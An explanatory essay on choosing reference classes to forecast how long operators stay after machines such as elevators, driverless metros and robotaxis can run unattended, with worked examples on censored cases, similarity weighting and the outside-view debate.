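# Choosing reference classes when forecasting the removal of human operators

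## What removing the operator means, and what a reference class is

Many machines that once needed a person at the controls now run without one, and forecasters use their histories to estimate when other machines will do the same. The usual examples are elevators, driverless metros, automatic aircraft landing and self-driving cars. An operator is a person who watches a machine while it works and can command it, whether on board or at a distance. Typically, engineers first built a machine that could do the job, and the operator left years later, left only some of the machines, or is still there. The forecaster wants to know how long after a machine can do the job the operator will leave.

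London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with trains that drive themselves and were designed to be able to run with no staff aboard. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, notes in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) that the line could run that way if required. In practice, a member of staff still rides along and closes the doors. Forecasters will draw very different lessons from the line depending on whether they count it as a railway that lost its drivers on its first day or one that has kept its operators for nearly four decades.

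### The control loop and the work around it

A control loop is the cycle that keeps a machine on course. *Control Systems*, from the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as sensing the current state, computing a correction, applying it and starting again. An automated train coming into a station measures its speed and its distance from the stopping point, calculates how hard to brake, brakes, and then measures again. A driver follows the same steps, using their eyes to sense the train's state and a brake handle to apply the correction.

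*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an operator's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A car with a blind-spot warning gathers and analyses information but leaves the driver to choose an action and steer. A claim that a machine can do the job may therefore be true of only some functions.

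Operators also do a good deal outside the normal running of the loop, including recovering from faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching for trouble and, when it comes, diagnosing the fault or taking over. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skill also fades without use, so the person who takes over is out of practice just when the process needs an unusually good operator.

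Railways have the same problem now. Europe's Rail, in its *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), looked at Swedish trains that would run automatically with a driver in the cab, and found the driver's role shifting towards monitoring, with more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation for the same project, some of the work moved to traffic controllers, whose workload went up because the information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing tools and procedures.

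Another part of the job is looking after people and surroundings. The Office of Rail and Road lists things that a driver's presence takes care of indirectly, such as noticing track defects or severe weather and responding to how passengers behave. An unattended railway has to do these things at least as well by other means. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), a study of Helsinki's metro drivers before a planned switch to full automation, found that the drivers also anticipated events around the train and linked the different people who kept the system going. It warned that automation that ignores those roles could lower service quality and raise safety issues.

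Somebody also has to answer for the outcome. When an obstacle detector stops an unattended train, the British principles call for a competent, authorised person to record the suspected cause, what resolved it, and that it is safe to continue. For driverless cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists acting as the responsible agent towards police, emergency responders and other authorities among the functions of a fleet's staff. Better sensors do not eliminate this duty, so a law or contract has to assign it to another person or organisation.

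### Stages of removal

Since the job has several parts, the operator tends to leave it in stages.

| Stage | What the machine does | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Part of the loop, such as holding a speed | The operator, who is already driving |
| Automatic running with an operator present | The moving, in normal conditions | The operator, who watches or waits for an alert |
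| Unattended running with remote assistance | The whole loop, including a safe stop | The machine first, then staff at a distance |
| Running with no standby staff | The whole loop and the recovery | The machine; people come only to repair it |

Industry scales roughly fit this table. SAE International's Levels 1 and 2 are assistance. At Level 3 the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to be ready. Railways have Grades of Automation. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich's *Automation in Railway* describes the driver at grade 2 as mostly monitoring the technical systems. Grade 3 has staff on the train but no driver in the cab, and grade 4 needs nobody aboard. The border between assistance and automatic running is not sharp, since a Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, which is similar to what happens on a grade 2 train.

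The border before unattended running is much firmer, because the machine needs a safe stop, meaning a state that it can reach quickly and without human help in which nobody is in danger. SAE International calls this a "minimal risk condition", and a Level 4 car must be able to reach one by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and parking. SAE International treats driving and this fallback as separate abilities, so a car may have the first without the second. Bainbridge recognized that a machine can just shut down where doing so is simple and cheap, but that someone or something has to keep an airborne aircraft flying.

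A machine also reaches a stage only within its operating domain, the places and conditions in which it is designed to work unattended. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The same vehicle might need a driver outside the base.

An operator who is no longer in the vehicle may still control or assist it from a distance. In remote driving, a person somewhere else brakes or steers in real time. SAE International does not count this as automation, and rightly, because the operator has only moved. In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond when the machine asks for help or gets stuck. For example, a car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does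 the driving. The "remote train operator" whom Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe as a new role on highly automated railways could fit either category, depending on whether that person watches and commands trains all the time or waits for a call.

Neither scale has a stage for running with no standby staff. Even at grade 4, the Office of Rail and Road wants passengers to be able to reach a controller at any time in an emergency. SAE International's levels depend on who drives and who performs the fallback, so a Level 4 car that requests advice every ten minutes has the same level as one that never does.

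The grades also describe what a line can do, which may differ from how its owner runs it. *Unattended Train Operation*, by researchers for the Community of Metros, found that some metros with grade 4 lines put attendants on every train for reasons such as customer service, and named this "Attended GoA4". An attendant who only helps passengers is not an operator in the strict sense, but the metro still pays someone to ride on each train.

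### Staff on duty per machine

A number is more use here than a label: the staff on duty divided by the machines in service. Take an invented fleet of 100 delivery vehicles. With a driver in each, the ratio is 1. Now take the drivers out, and suppose that each vehicle asks for help twice an hour and each call lasts three minutes. The work is

machines × calls per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60 = 100 × 2 × 3 ÷ 60 = 10 people,

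a ratio of 0.10. If better software cuts the calls to one every five hours, the same sum gives one person. The fleet will need more than that in practice, because calls bunch up (one flooded street can stop twenty vehicles) and somebody has to drive out to those that stay stuck. Say three assistants and two roadside staff, for a ratio of 0.05.

Both halves of the ratio have to refer to the same moment. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees, so keeping 100 drivers on duty day and night requires about 420 on the payroll. A company that compared its five people on duty with those 420 would overstate the change about fourfold.

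Real figures are incomplete. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *Advice, not control* (2026), reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, a ratio of roughly 0.02, but the number of calls behind such ratios is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asked seven American companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. A low ratio is not always a good sign, because the danger is that a confused vehicle will fail to call. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, told AutoVision News, for *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls are a concern for economies of scale, not for safety.

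*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* presents data from 23 metro lines suggesting that unattended running could cut staff by 30% to 70%, which would still leave 30% to 70% of staff in place.

How low the ratio can go depends on whether one person can serve many machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a human for the rest. If the remaining 1% is advice over a video link, one person can give it to 100 machines. If it is manual work at a mine in Chile, Lee's example, someone has to be there, and 100 machines at 100 remote sites may need 100 people. Cotra would track the number of humans still needed as it shrinks, which is the same idea as the staffing ratio applied to a whole economy.

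### Reference class, base rate, outside view and inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year, when the team had a syllabus and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared. Fox thought about 40% had never finished, and he could not recall a group that had needed less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

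The first estimates came from the **inside view**, which is forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself, such as the plan and the speed of the first chapters. Fox's second answer came from the **outside view**, which is forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases. The **reference class** is the set of similar cases, here the other curriculum teams. The **base rate** is how often, or how fast, the event happened within that class. In this class, 60% of the teams finished, and they took seven to ten years. A forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts for what is special about the case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the adjusted forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate.

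Fox had known the other teams' history all along, but his first estimate had still been as optimistic as everyone else's. This common pattern is called the planning fallacy. Buehler (1994) describes it as confidence that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen. If Fox had thought of single-author textbooks instead, he might have given quite different numbers.

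For operators, the reference class might be transport machines that became able to run unattended, and the base rate would be the share that lost their operators and the time it took. The inside view would look at how often the new machine needs help, what its operators earn and what the regulator demands. Fox's 40% matter here too, because a forecast based only on finished textbooks would have been seven to ten years and would have missed the large chance of no book at all. In many operator cases, the operator is still in place and only a minimum lag is known (statisticians call these cases "censored"). If the event is a train with no staff aboard, Docklands is one of these cases, and its wait had lasted at least 37 years by 2024. Leaving such cases out, or entering 37 years as the final figure, makes removal look faster than it is.

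### When the clock starts and stops

Writers measure the lag between different start and end points. For elevators, *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* (Miller, 2026) counts 25 years from the first elevator that could run itself to the first office tower whose elevators did. A blog post, *The Awkward Robot Overlap*, counts 70 years, from about 1900 to the 1970s, when most elevators ran without an operator.

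A hypothetical example shows how much the date of removal can depend on what counts as removal. Engineers demonstrate a machine on a test site in year 0. In year 10, the first one able to run unattended enters ordinary service, with an operator aboard as a precaution. In year 15, one runs in service with nobody aboard. Half of all such machines run unattended by year 25 and nearly all by year 35. The last operator retires in year 50.

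| Clock starts at | Half of machines | Nearly all | Occupation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 25 years | 35 years | 50 years |
| First capable machine in service | 15 years | 25 years | 40 years |
| First unattended service | 10 years | 20 years | 35 years |

The 10 and the 50 both describe the same history. The most useful single measure for comparing cases is the removal lag, which is the number of years between the first machine that could run unattended in real service and the date when most such machines ran unattended. Here it is 15 years. A demonstration is a poor starting point because a company can stage one under conditions it chose itself, and the end of an occupation is a poor endpoint because a few holdouts can delay it by decades.

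Even "half of machines" depends on how quickly owners replace machines and expand their fleets. If a machine lasts 30 years and owners replace an equal number every year, half the stock will still have operators 15 years after the last attended model was sold, even if neither fear nor regulation slows adoption. In a growing fleet, the unattended share can rise without any operator losing a job. If owners add 150 unattended machines to 100 attended ones, 60% of the fleet runs unattended. Counting machines therefore suits someone worried about machines that nobody watches, but someone worried about employment should count operators.

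Whatever the choice, time in the new case has to be counted from the same kind of event as in the old ones. Suppose a forecaster remembers that the invented machine "took 50 years" and adds this to the date of a similar machine's first unattended service, in its own year 15, to get a forecast of year 65. If the second machine repeats the history of the first exactly, its last operator will retire in year 50, 15 years before the forecast date, and half the machines will be running unattended by year 25.

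## Theory and experiments on choosing a reference class

Kahneman recalls in *Reference Class Forecasting: An Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) that the right class for a team writing a new curriculum was "pretty obvious". The right class is much less obvious for a machine that may lose its operator. A hypothetical harbour ferry, for example, can cross, dock and reach a safe stop by itself. It runs a fixed route, as a metro does, but it shares the water with boats that are not centrally controlled, and it has a licensed captain and carries passengers who could drown. A forecaster could reasonably class it with metros, cargo ships or airliners, and would get a different answer from each class.

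### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*. Everything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the same event may be common in one class and rare in another. Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives. Smith belongs to both groups, so his chance of benefiting could be 10% or 90%. It could also be any other figure, because English consumptives may be a tiny and unusual part of each group.

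The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) to use the narrowest class for which they can get reliable statistics. For Smith, this would be English consumptives in Madeira, if enough of them had gone there and someone had kept records. Reichenbach thought that without such records no formal rule could settle the matter, and that Smith should find out about people who belong to both classes. For the ferry too, it is more productive to look for vessels on fixed routes, even if there are only two or three, than to argue about whether the ferry is more like a metro or a ship.

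In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what Smith's chance of benefiting really is. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always the probability of something given something else. The probability of benefiting given that a person is English can then differ from the probability given that the person is consumptive without contradicting it. But Smith still has to know which of these probabilities to act on when deciding whether to board the ship. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains, and it is the one forecasters face.

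### Broad classes and narrow ones

Much depends on what Reichenbach meant by "reliable". A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer past cases, so its average owes more to luck. If the cases are independent, the typical error of a class average follows from

error² = mismatch² + spread² ÷ number of cases

where the spread is the standard deviation of the lags in the class, and the mismatch is the gap between the true average of that class and the true average for machines like the new one.

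In an invented example, a forecaster has records of 100 transport machines of all kinds, with a spread of 30 years and a mismatch of 15 years. The error is √(15² + 30²/100), or 15.3 years. A narrow class of four machines has a spread of 20 years and a mismatch of 5 years, so its error is smaller, at √(5² + 20²/4), or 11.2 years. With the same spread and mismatch, the narrow class's error would be 15.0 years if it had two machines, almost the same as the broad class's, and 20.6 years if it had one.

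Past records can show the spread but not the mismatch, which depends on machines whose outcomes are still in the future. Forecasters with plenty of data get around this by testing different reference classes on past cases. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* predicts a company's earnings from past companies with similar earnings histories. It compares different numbers of matches on data from 1979 to 1995, and the average error is smallest with 90 matches, each chosen on two years of history. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) builds a separate group of peers for each company and selects the groups whose forecast distribution of sales is closest to the actual one.

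A blog post, *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that the outside view is a kind of regression. A forecaster could record the staff, budget and incentives of many projects, along with the time their managers expected them to take, and estimate from these data how much each feature matters, instead of debating which projects belong in the class. Projects would then belong to the class to different degrees. This is sensible with hundreds of projects. But a regression on five machines with four features will usually fit all five lags exactly, whatever they are, so the fit is no evidence that it can predict the lag of another machine.

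### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasters should worry less about finding the ideal reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson applied the outside view to the possibility that AI will bring a sudden jump in growth. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he forecast that another transition would be substantially overdue within a century, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to a month. The gains to early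 adopters seemed to have shrunk with each transition, so he also thought it unlikely that one AI in a basement would take over the world. He warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, as they had for dotcom companies.

One of two main objections to some uses of the outside view by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, appears in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In this dialogue, Plato argues that death resembles sleep, so the dead must return to life as sleepers wake. His opponent asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Both can claim to take the outside view, but they have no way to test which resemblance matters.

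In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks a different reference class. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky could class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

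The other objection is that the experiments support the outside view only where the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered 1 day before. In another, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished 3 days before. Yudkowsky compares these forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Self-improving AI differs from farming much more than one essay or round of Christmas shopping differs from another, so he would rather reason about causes there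 and accept weak, vague predictions.

In the comments on the same post, Hanson was more conciliatory than the dispute's reputation suggests. He denied trying to end the discussion and said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, with outside views relying on abstractions close to the surface of familiar things and inside views relying on deeper abstractions and longer chains of inference. He proposed comparing the abstractions directly, by how reliable and ambiguous each one is and how well it has served people before. Yudkowsky had no objection to that, but he did object to the suggestion that anyone who rejects an outside view is showing off.

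The question is then which abstraction has better support, and neither label settles it. For the ferry, a forecaster has to defend either "vehicle on a fixed route" or "vehicle with a licensed captain" as the description that matters. Yudkowsky's barrel test helps less here than one would hope, because elevators, metros and airliners are so varied that almost any new machine will differ from them no more than they do from each other. The lags in such a mixed class will be so scattered that knowing a machine belongs to it does little to help predict that machine's lag.

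Plato's one good point in the dialogue is that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. If you have only seen humans sleep, eight hours is a reasonable first guess for a cat, as long as you hold it much less confidently than you would for another human. His opponent answers that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landings to average, by calculating how its parts would behave. They could do this because they understood those parts very precisely. Nobody can calculate that precisely what a regulator or a captains' union will do in fifteen years, so anyone forecasting the removal of operators has a weak outside view and a weak inside view, and should use both.

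### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the phrase

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he asked them to stop using the term. He had noticed people applying it to many things besides reference classes, including extrapolating a trend, blending several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting claims that sound weird, and just having a low prior. He also listed things that people call the inside view. That list was equally mixed, and one well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

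The confusion matters because the experiments support the use of reference classes, but people cite them to support everything else they call the outside view. Kokotajlo's example is a person who suspects a bias in one direction, moves the estimate the other way and credits the outside view for the correction. The person chooses the size of the correction by intuition and has not looked for other biases. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using. He also distinguishes reference class forecasting from analogy, which requires fewer cases and less similarity. He added this distinction after Yudkowsky pointed out that people often call one by the other's name.

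One reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo's remedy too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer wanted only for speakers to think about what they mean and for listeners to ask them. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but kept his own proposal. Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth transitions an "outside view" had oversold them, but kept using the term because they saw looking for patterns and looking at mechanisms as different ways of thinking.

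The reviewers are probably right that the phrase is worth keeping. Banning it would not prevent abuse, since a forecaster could still pick five cases that all came out the same way and call them a reference class. But Kokotajlo's distinction between a reference class and an analogy is very useful for forecasting the removal of operators. Someone who says that driverless trucks will take decades because elevators did is drawing an analogy, and adding metros and airliners gives three analogies rather than a reference class.

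### How far estimates spread

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used many reference classes, instead of arguing for one, to estimate how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people in every area) is to cause human extinction by 2070. Here are the weighted averages for four of the classes.

| Reference class | What is counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
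| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |
| AI systems to date | Estimated chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% |

The bottom figure is more than a thousand times the top one. The choice of average also matters within a class. For intelligent species, a geometric mean gives 0.5% instead of 6.7%. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined.

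The row for earlier inventions is interesting because no invention has ever caused human extinction, and the estimate is still not zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), which in effect adds half an event and one case to the record:

estimated chance = (events + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1)

With no events in 81 cases, the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. With none in seven, it is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. Freitas-Groff's own estimates for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%. People who agree that there have been no extinctions can therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about how many inventions ever looked threatening.

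Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but "not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread shows what range is reasonable, and one can see which class a high or low forecast depends on. For example, worry about AI rises with the weight one gives to what humans did to other animals. This is a good defence of reporting several classes side by side, but not of reporting only one. Freitas-Groff also cites Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, which found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Those forecasters also had to choose among classes, so the choice is evidently manageable for some questions, though mostly for ones that resolve within a few years.

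### Unfinished cases

Leaving out unfinished cases makes removal look faster than it is. Suppose a forecaster knows of two machines whose operators were removed 25 and 50 years after the machines could run unattended, and a third that has been able to run unattended for 60 years but still has its operator. The two completed lags average 37.5 years, but including the third raises the average to at least 45. Airliners, which still have pilots, are a real example of an unfinished case.

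| Treatment of the third machine | Calculation | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | (25 + 50) ÷ 2 | 37.5 years |
| Pretend that its operator left in year 60 | (25 + 50 + 60) ÷ 3 | 45 years |
| Count its years of waiting but no removal | (25 + 50 + 60) ÷ 2 | 67.5 years |

The last row is right if the operator has the same chance of leaving in every year. If r is that yearly rate, the likelihood of two removals in 135 years of waiting is proportional to r² × e^(−135r). This is largest when r = 2/135, or about 1.5% a year, which gives a mean lag of 1/r = 135/2 = 67.5 years. The 60 years count towards the 135 because the machine could have lost its operator in any of them, but they add nothing to the number of removals because it kept its operator throughout.

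For a new machine, a mean of 37.5 years implies a 23% chance that the operator will be removed in the next ten years, while a mean of 67.5 years implies a 14% chance.

The constant rate is a strong assumption. It implies that the time already passed does not affect how much longer an operator will stay, so the operator who has stayed for 60 years should on average stay for another 67.5. It also implies that about a quarter of operators leave within 20 years, although none of these three did. The rate may rise as the machines improve and the old ones wear out. It may also fall, because the easy removals happen early and the remaining cases are those with a stubborn regulator or a very expensive kind of accident. Three machines are too few to show whether the rate rises or falls, or whether all three share one rate, which the calculation also assumes.

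The formula's biggest drawback may be that it assumes every operator eventually leaves. If some never will, like the curriculum teams that never finished, the class as a whole has no mean lag. The forecaster should then give two numbers, the share of operators who leave and how long those operators take to leave, rather than merge them into a single estimate of 67.5 years.

Two removals are also too few to estimate the mean precisely. Even if the rate is constant, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly 20 years to more than 500.

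A forecaster can avoid assuming a constant rate by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here it estimates the share of machines that still have operators after a given number of years. That share is 100% until year 25, two-thirds until year 50 and one-third after that. The median lag is therefore 50 years, when the share first falls below half. Assuming a constant rate gives a similar median of 47 years (67.5 × 0.693). The two methods diverge only after year 60, where Kaplan–Meier gives no estimate and the constant-rate method assumes that the same rate continues. With so few cases, the median is safer to report than the mean.

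This arithmetic cannot help if the reference class leaves out the unfinished cases. People remember elevators as an example of automation because the operators left. They are less likely to think of a machine that still has its operator, so a forecaster who collects examples from memory will tend to choose ones with short lags.

### Weighting cases by similarity

Forecasters can also keep all of the cases and give more weight to those that resemble the new one. The usual formula is

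forecast = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where x is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one, often on a scale from 0 to 1. If every s is the same, the result is the ordinary average of the reference class. If one s is 1 and the rest are 0, it is a single analogy.

The same weights can go into the constant-rate estimate: add up the weighted years of waiting and divide by the weighted number of removals. Suppose that the ferry's forecaster gives the 25-year case a similarity of 0.9, the 50-year case 0.5 and the unfinished case 0.3. The mean lag is

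(0.9 × 25 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 60) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 47 years.

A colleague who thinks the ferry is mostly like the unfinished case swaps the 0.9 and the 0.3, and gets 108 years. With weighting, forecasters still disagree, but about the weights instead of which cases belong in the class. The weights are at least easier to see and to vary.

The weight given to any one case matters much less in a large class. Doubling the weight of one case among 100 equally weighted cases moves the average about 1% of the way towards that case. In a class of three, it moves the average 25% of the way.

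### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a fixed procedure makes analogies more useful in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. An expert reads about a conflict, lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and notes which possible decision each past outcome matches. An administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast from these answers. This removes one opportunity for bias, because the expert cannot look over the list and then reason towards a preferred result.

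The tests used eight real conflicts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which reports a companion study by the same two researchers, mentions a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and management. Experts using unaided judgement picked the parties' actual decision 32% of the time, compared with 29% for undergraduates and 28% expected from guessing.

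With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were correct. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one, 60% of forecasts were correct. Working together did not make experts' forecasts more accurate.

In Green's tests of these methods, 41 experts made 60 solo forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without. The improvement of 14 percentage points would have a standard error of about 8 if the forecasts were independent. They all concern the same eight conflicts, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the improvement, though encouraging, could be partly luck. The 60% for experts with two analogies and direct experience is even harder to interpret, because experts were not randomly assigned to that group. They may have known more about the subject, or may have been working on conflicts that were easier to forecast. In the same tests,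 analogies were less accurate than having groups of students act out the conflicts, which produced the right decision 62% of the time.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) found a smaller gain when they used structured analogies to forecast the impact of special events, such as conflicts and epidemics. Accuracy improved by 8.4% on average over unaided judgement, and by more when forecasters had greater expertise or used more analogies and more relevant ones. Green and Armstrong also found that structured analogies improved accuracy and that having more than one analogy helped.

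Business decisions offer more past cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) carried out two studies in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. They found that forming a whole reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker already knew. The first study looked at private-equity investments, in which a firm buys a stake in a company and hopes to sell it for more. An article that Lovallo co-wrote for the consultancy McKinsey describes a similar exercise, in which a group at a private-equity company had to forecast an ongoing investment by tracing its key steps and milestones from beginning to end. This bottom-up approach is the inside view.

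This result applies directly to forecasts about removing operators. Everybody in the debate already knows about elevators and self-driving cars, but familiarity is a poor reason to include them in the reference class. Searching for obscure machines, including ones whose operators were not removed, is closer to what worked.

The second study predicted film revenues using Lovallo and colleagues' "similarity-based forecasting", which combines a reference class with judgements about how similar each case is to the one being forecast. This method produced better forecasts than regression models, plausibly because people notice resemblances between films that are hard to write down as variables. The result gives some support to weighting cases by judgement, at least where there are enough films for errors in the individual weights to cancel out.

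The largest practical use of reference classes is in infrastructure. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg compares transport project costs over 70 years and blames persistent forecasting errors on optimism and strategic misrepresentation (promoters distorting the numbers to get a project approved). In the rail projects he studied with Holm and Buhl (2005), passenger numbers were on average about 51% below the forecast. Planners first used reference class forecasting in 2004, on the Edinburgh tram, and the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005. Planners have also used it for London's Crossrail, according to *The outside view*, a chapter on corporate decisions.

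The planner gathers comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns and places the new project in that distribution. Suppose that 40 out of 50 past tram lines went over budget by 60% or less. A city that will accept a one-in-five chance of overspending on a tram line estimated at £100 million should budget £160 million. The planner does not have to know why the old estimates were too low. The old overruns already reflect optimism and shaded estimates, and the new one will too, as long as the people and incentives are much the same.

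### From films and bridges to a handful of inventions

These successes may not carry over to a reference class of four or five inventions, some of which lost their operators and some of which kept them. Films and bridges are numerous and fairly similar to others of their kind, and the studios and planning departments know how nearly all of them turned out. A new tram line can be treated as another draw from the same population as earlier ones. Elevators and airliners, however, came about in different decades under different regulators, and they fail in different ways.

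Adding more machines of one kind to a reference class provides less evidence than adding the same number of independent cases. Suppose twenty metro lines were bought from the same few suppliers and run under rules that their regulators copied from each other. If the suppliers and the rules explain most of what happened, the twenty lines may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent cases.

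The experiments also didn't test forecasts of timing. Green and Armstrong's experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, and choosing correctly 46% of the time doesn't show that someone can predict the year in which something will happen. Reference class forecasting works in infrastructure largely because planners err in a consistent direction. To find out whether automation forecasts do too, we have to look at how past ones scored, and if they don't, a reference class has no consistent bias to remove.

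A large class also lets the forecaster check the method by setting aside a tenth of the films, forecasting them from the rest and measuring the errors. The same check on the three machines above shows large errors. Using the 25-year and 50-year cases to forecast each other gives one forecast that is double the true figure and one that is half of it. Their average, 37.5 years, is already more than 22 years too short for the third machine, which still has its operator.

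A small class can still show a range and make the assumptions visible. Even for this, the forecaster should write down the rule for inclusion before looking up any lags. For the ferry, the rule might be "every passenger vehicle on a fixed route that could run unattended in ordinary service before 2010". The forecaster then includes every vehicle that meets the rule, even those whose operators were never removed.

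## Elevators and telephone switchboards

Forecasters tend to cite the elevator first. Miller remarks that everyone who talks about automated vehicles eventually brings it up, usually to argue that public fear can hold back a machine that is ready. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a story for American public radio, Henn recounts that driverless elevators arrived in 1900 and people hated them. Then, in 1945, New York's operators went on strike, keeping one and a half million office workers from their jobs and costing the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners demanded a change, manufacturers ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding the elevators, and the public came to accept them.

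Miller used to tell the same story, but he now thinks that the strike did not close the 25-year gap and that four ordinary forces had to combine before office towers could do without operators. Patents, prices and census counts support his view of the strike. They also show that the elevator of 1900 could not have replaced the operators in an office tower, even if riders had trusted it.

### What each invention took over

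Early elevator operators controlled the car by hand, lined it up with the floor, worked the doors and decided whom to pick up on the way. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time over about sixty years. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, starts with an 1886 push-button design in which the rider had to hold the button down until the car arrived. An 1891 design needed only one push, and the car stopped automatically at the right floor. But a switch under the car's floor disabled the call buttons on the landings when somebody stepped in, so the elevator could carry only one passenger or group at a time.

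From 1898 Otis sold a push-button elevator for private houses. A drum geared to the motor tracked the car's position, then slowed and stopped it at the chosen floor, and the car could not move while a door was open. According to a brochure Gray quotes, the house would need no regular attendant and a child could work the elevator safely. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia recommended the designers for a medal. Its reviewers thought an elevator for a busy public building was simpler to design, because the designer could leave much to the operator's judgement.

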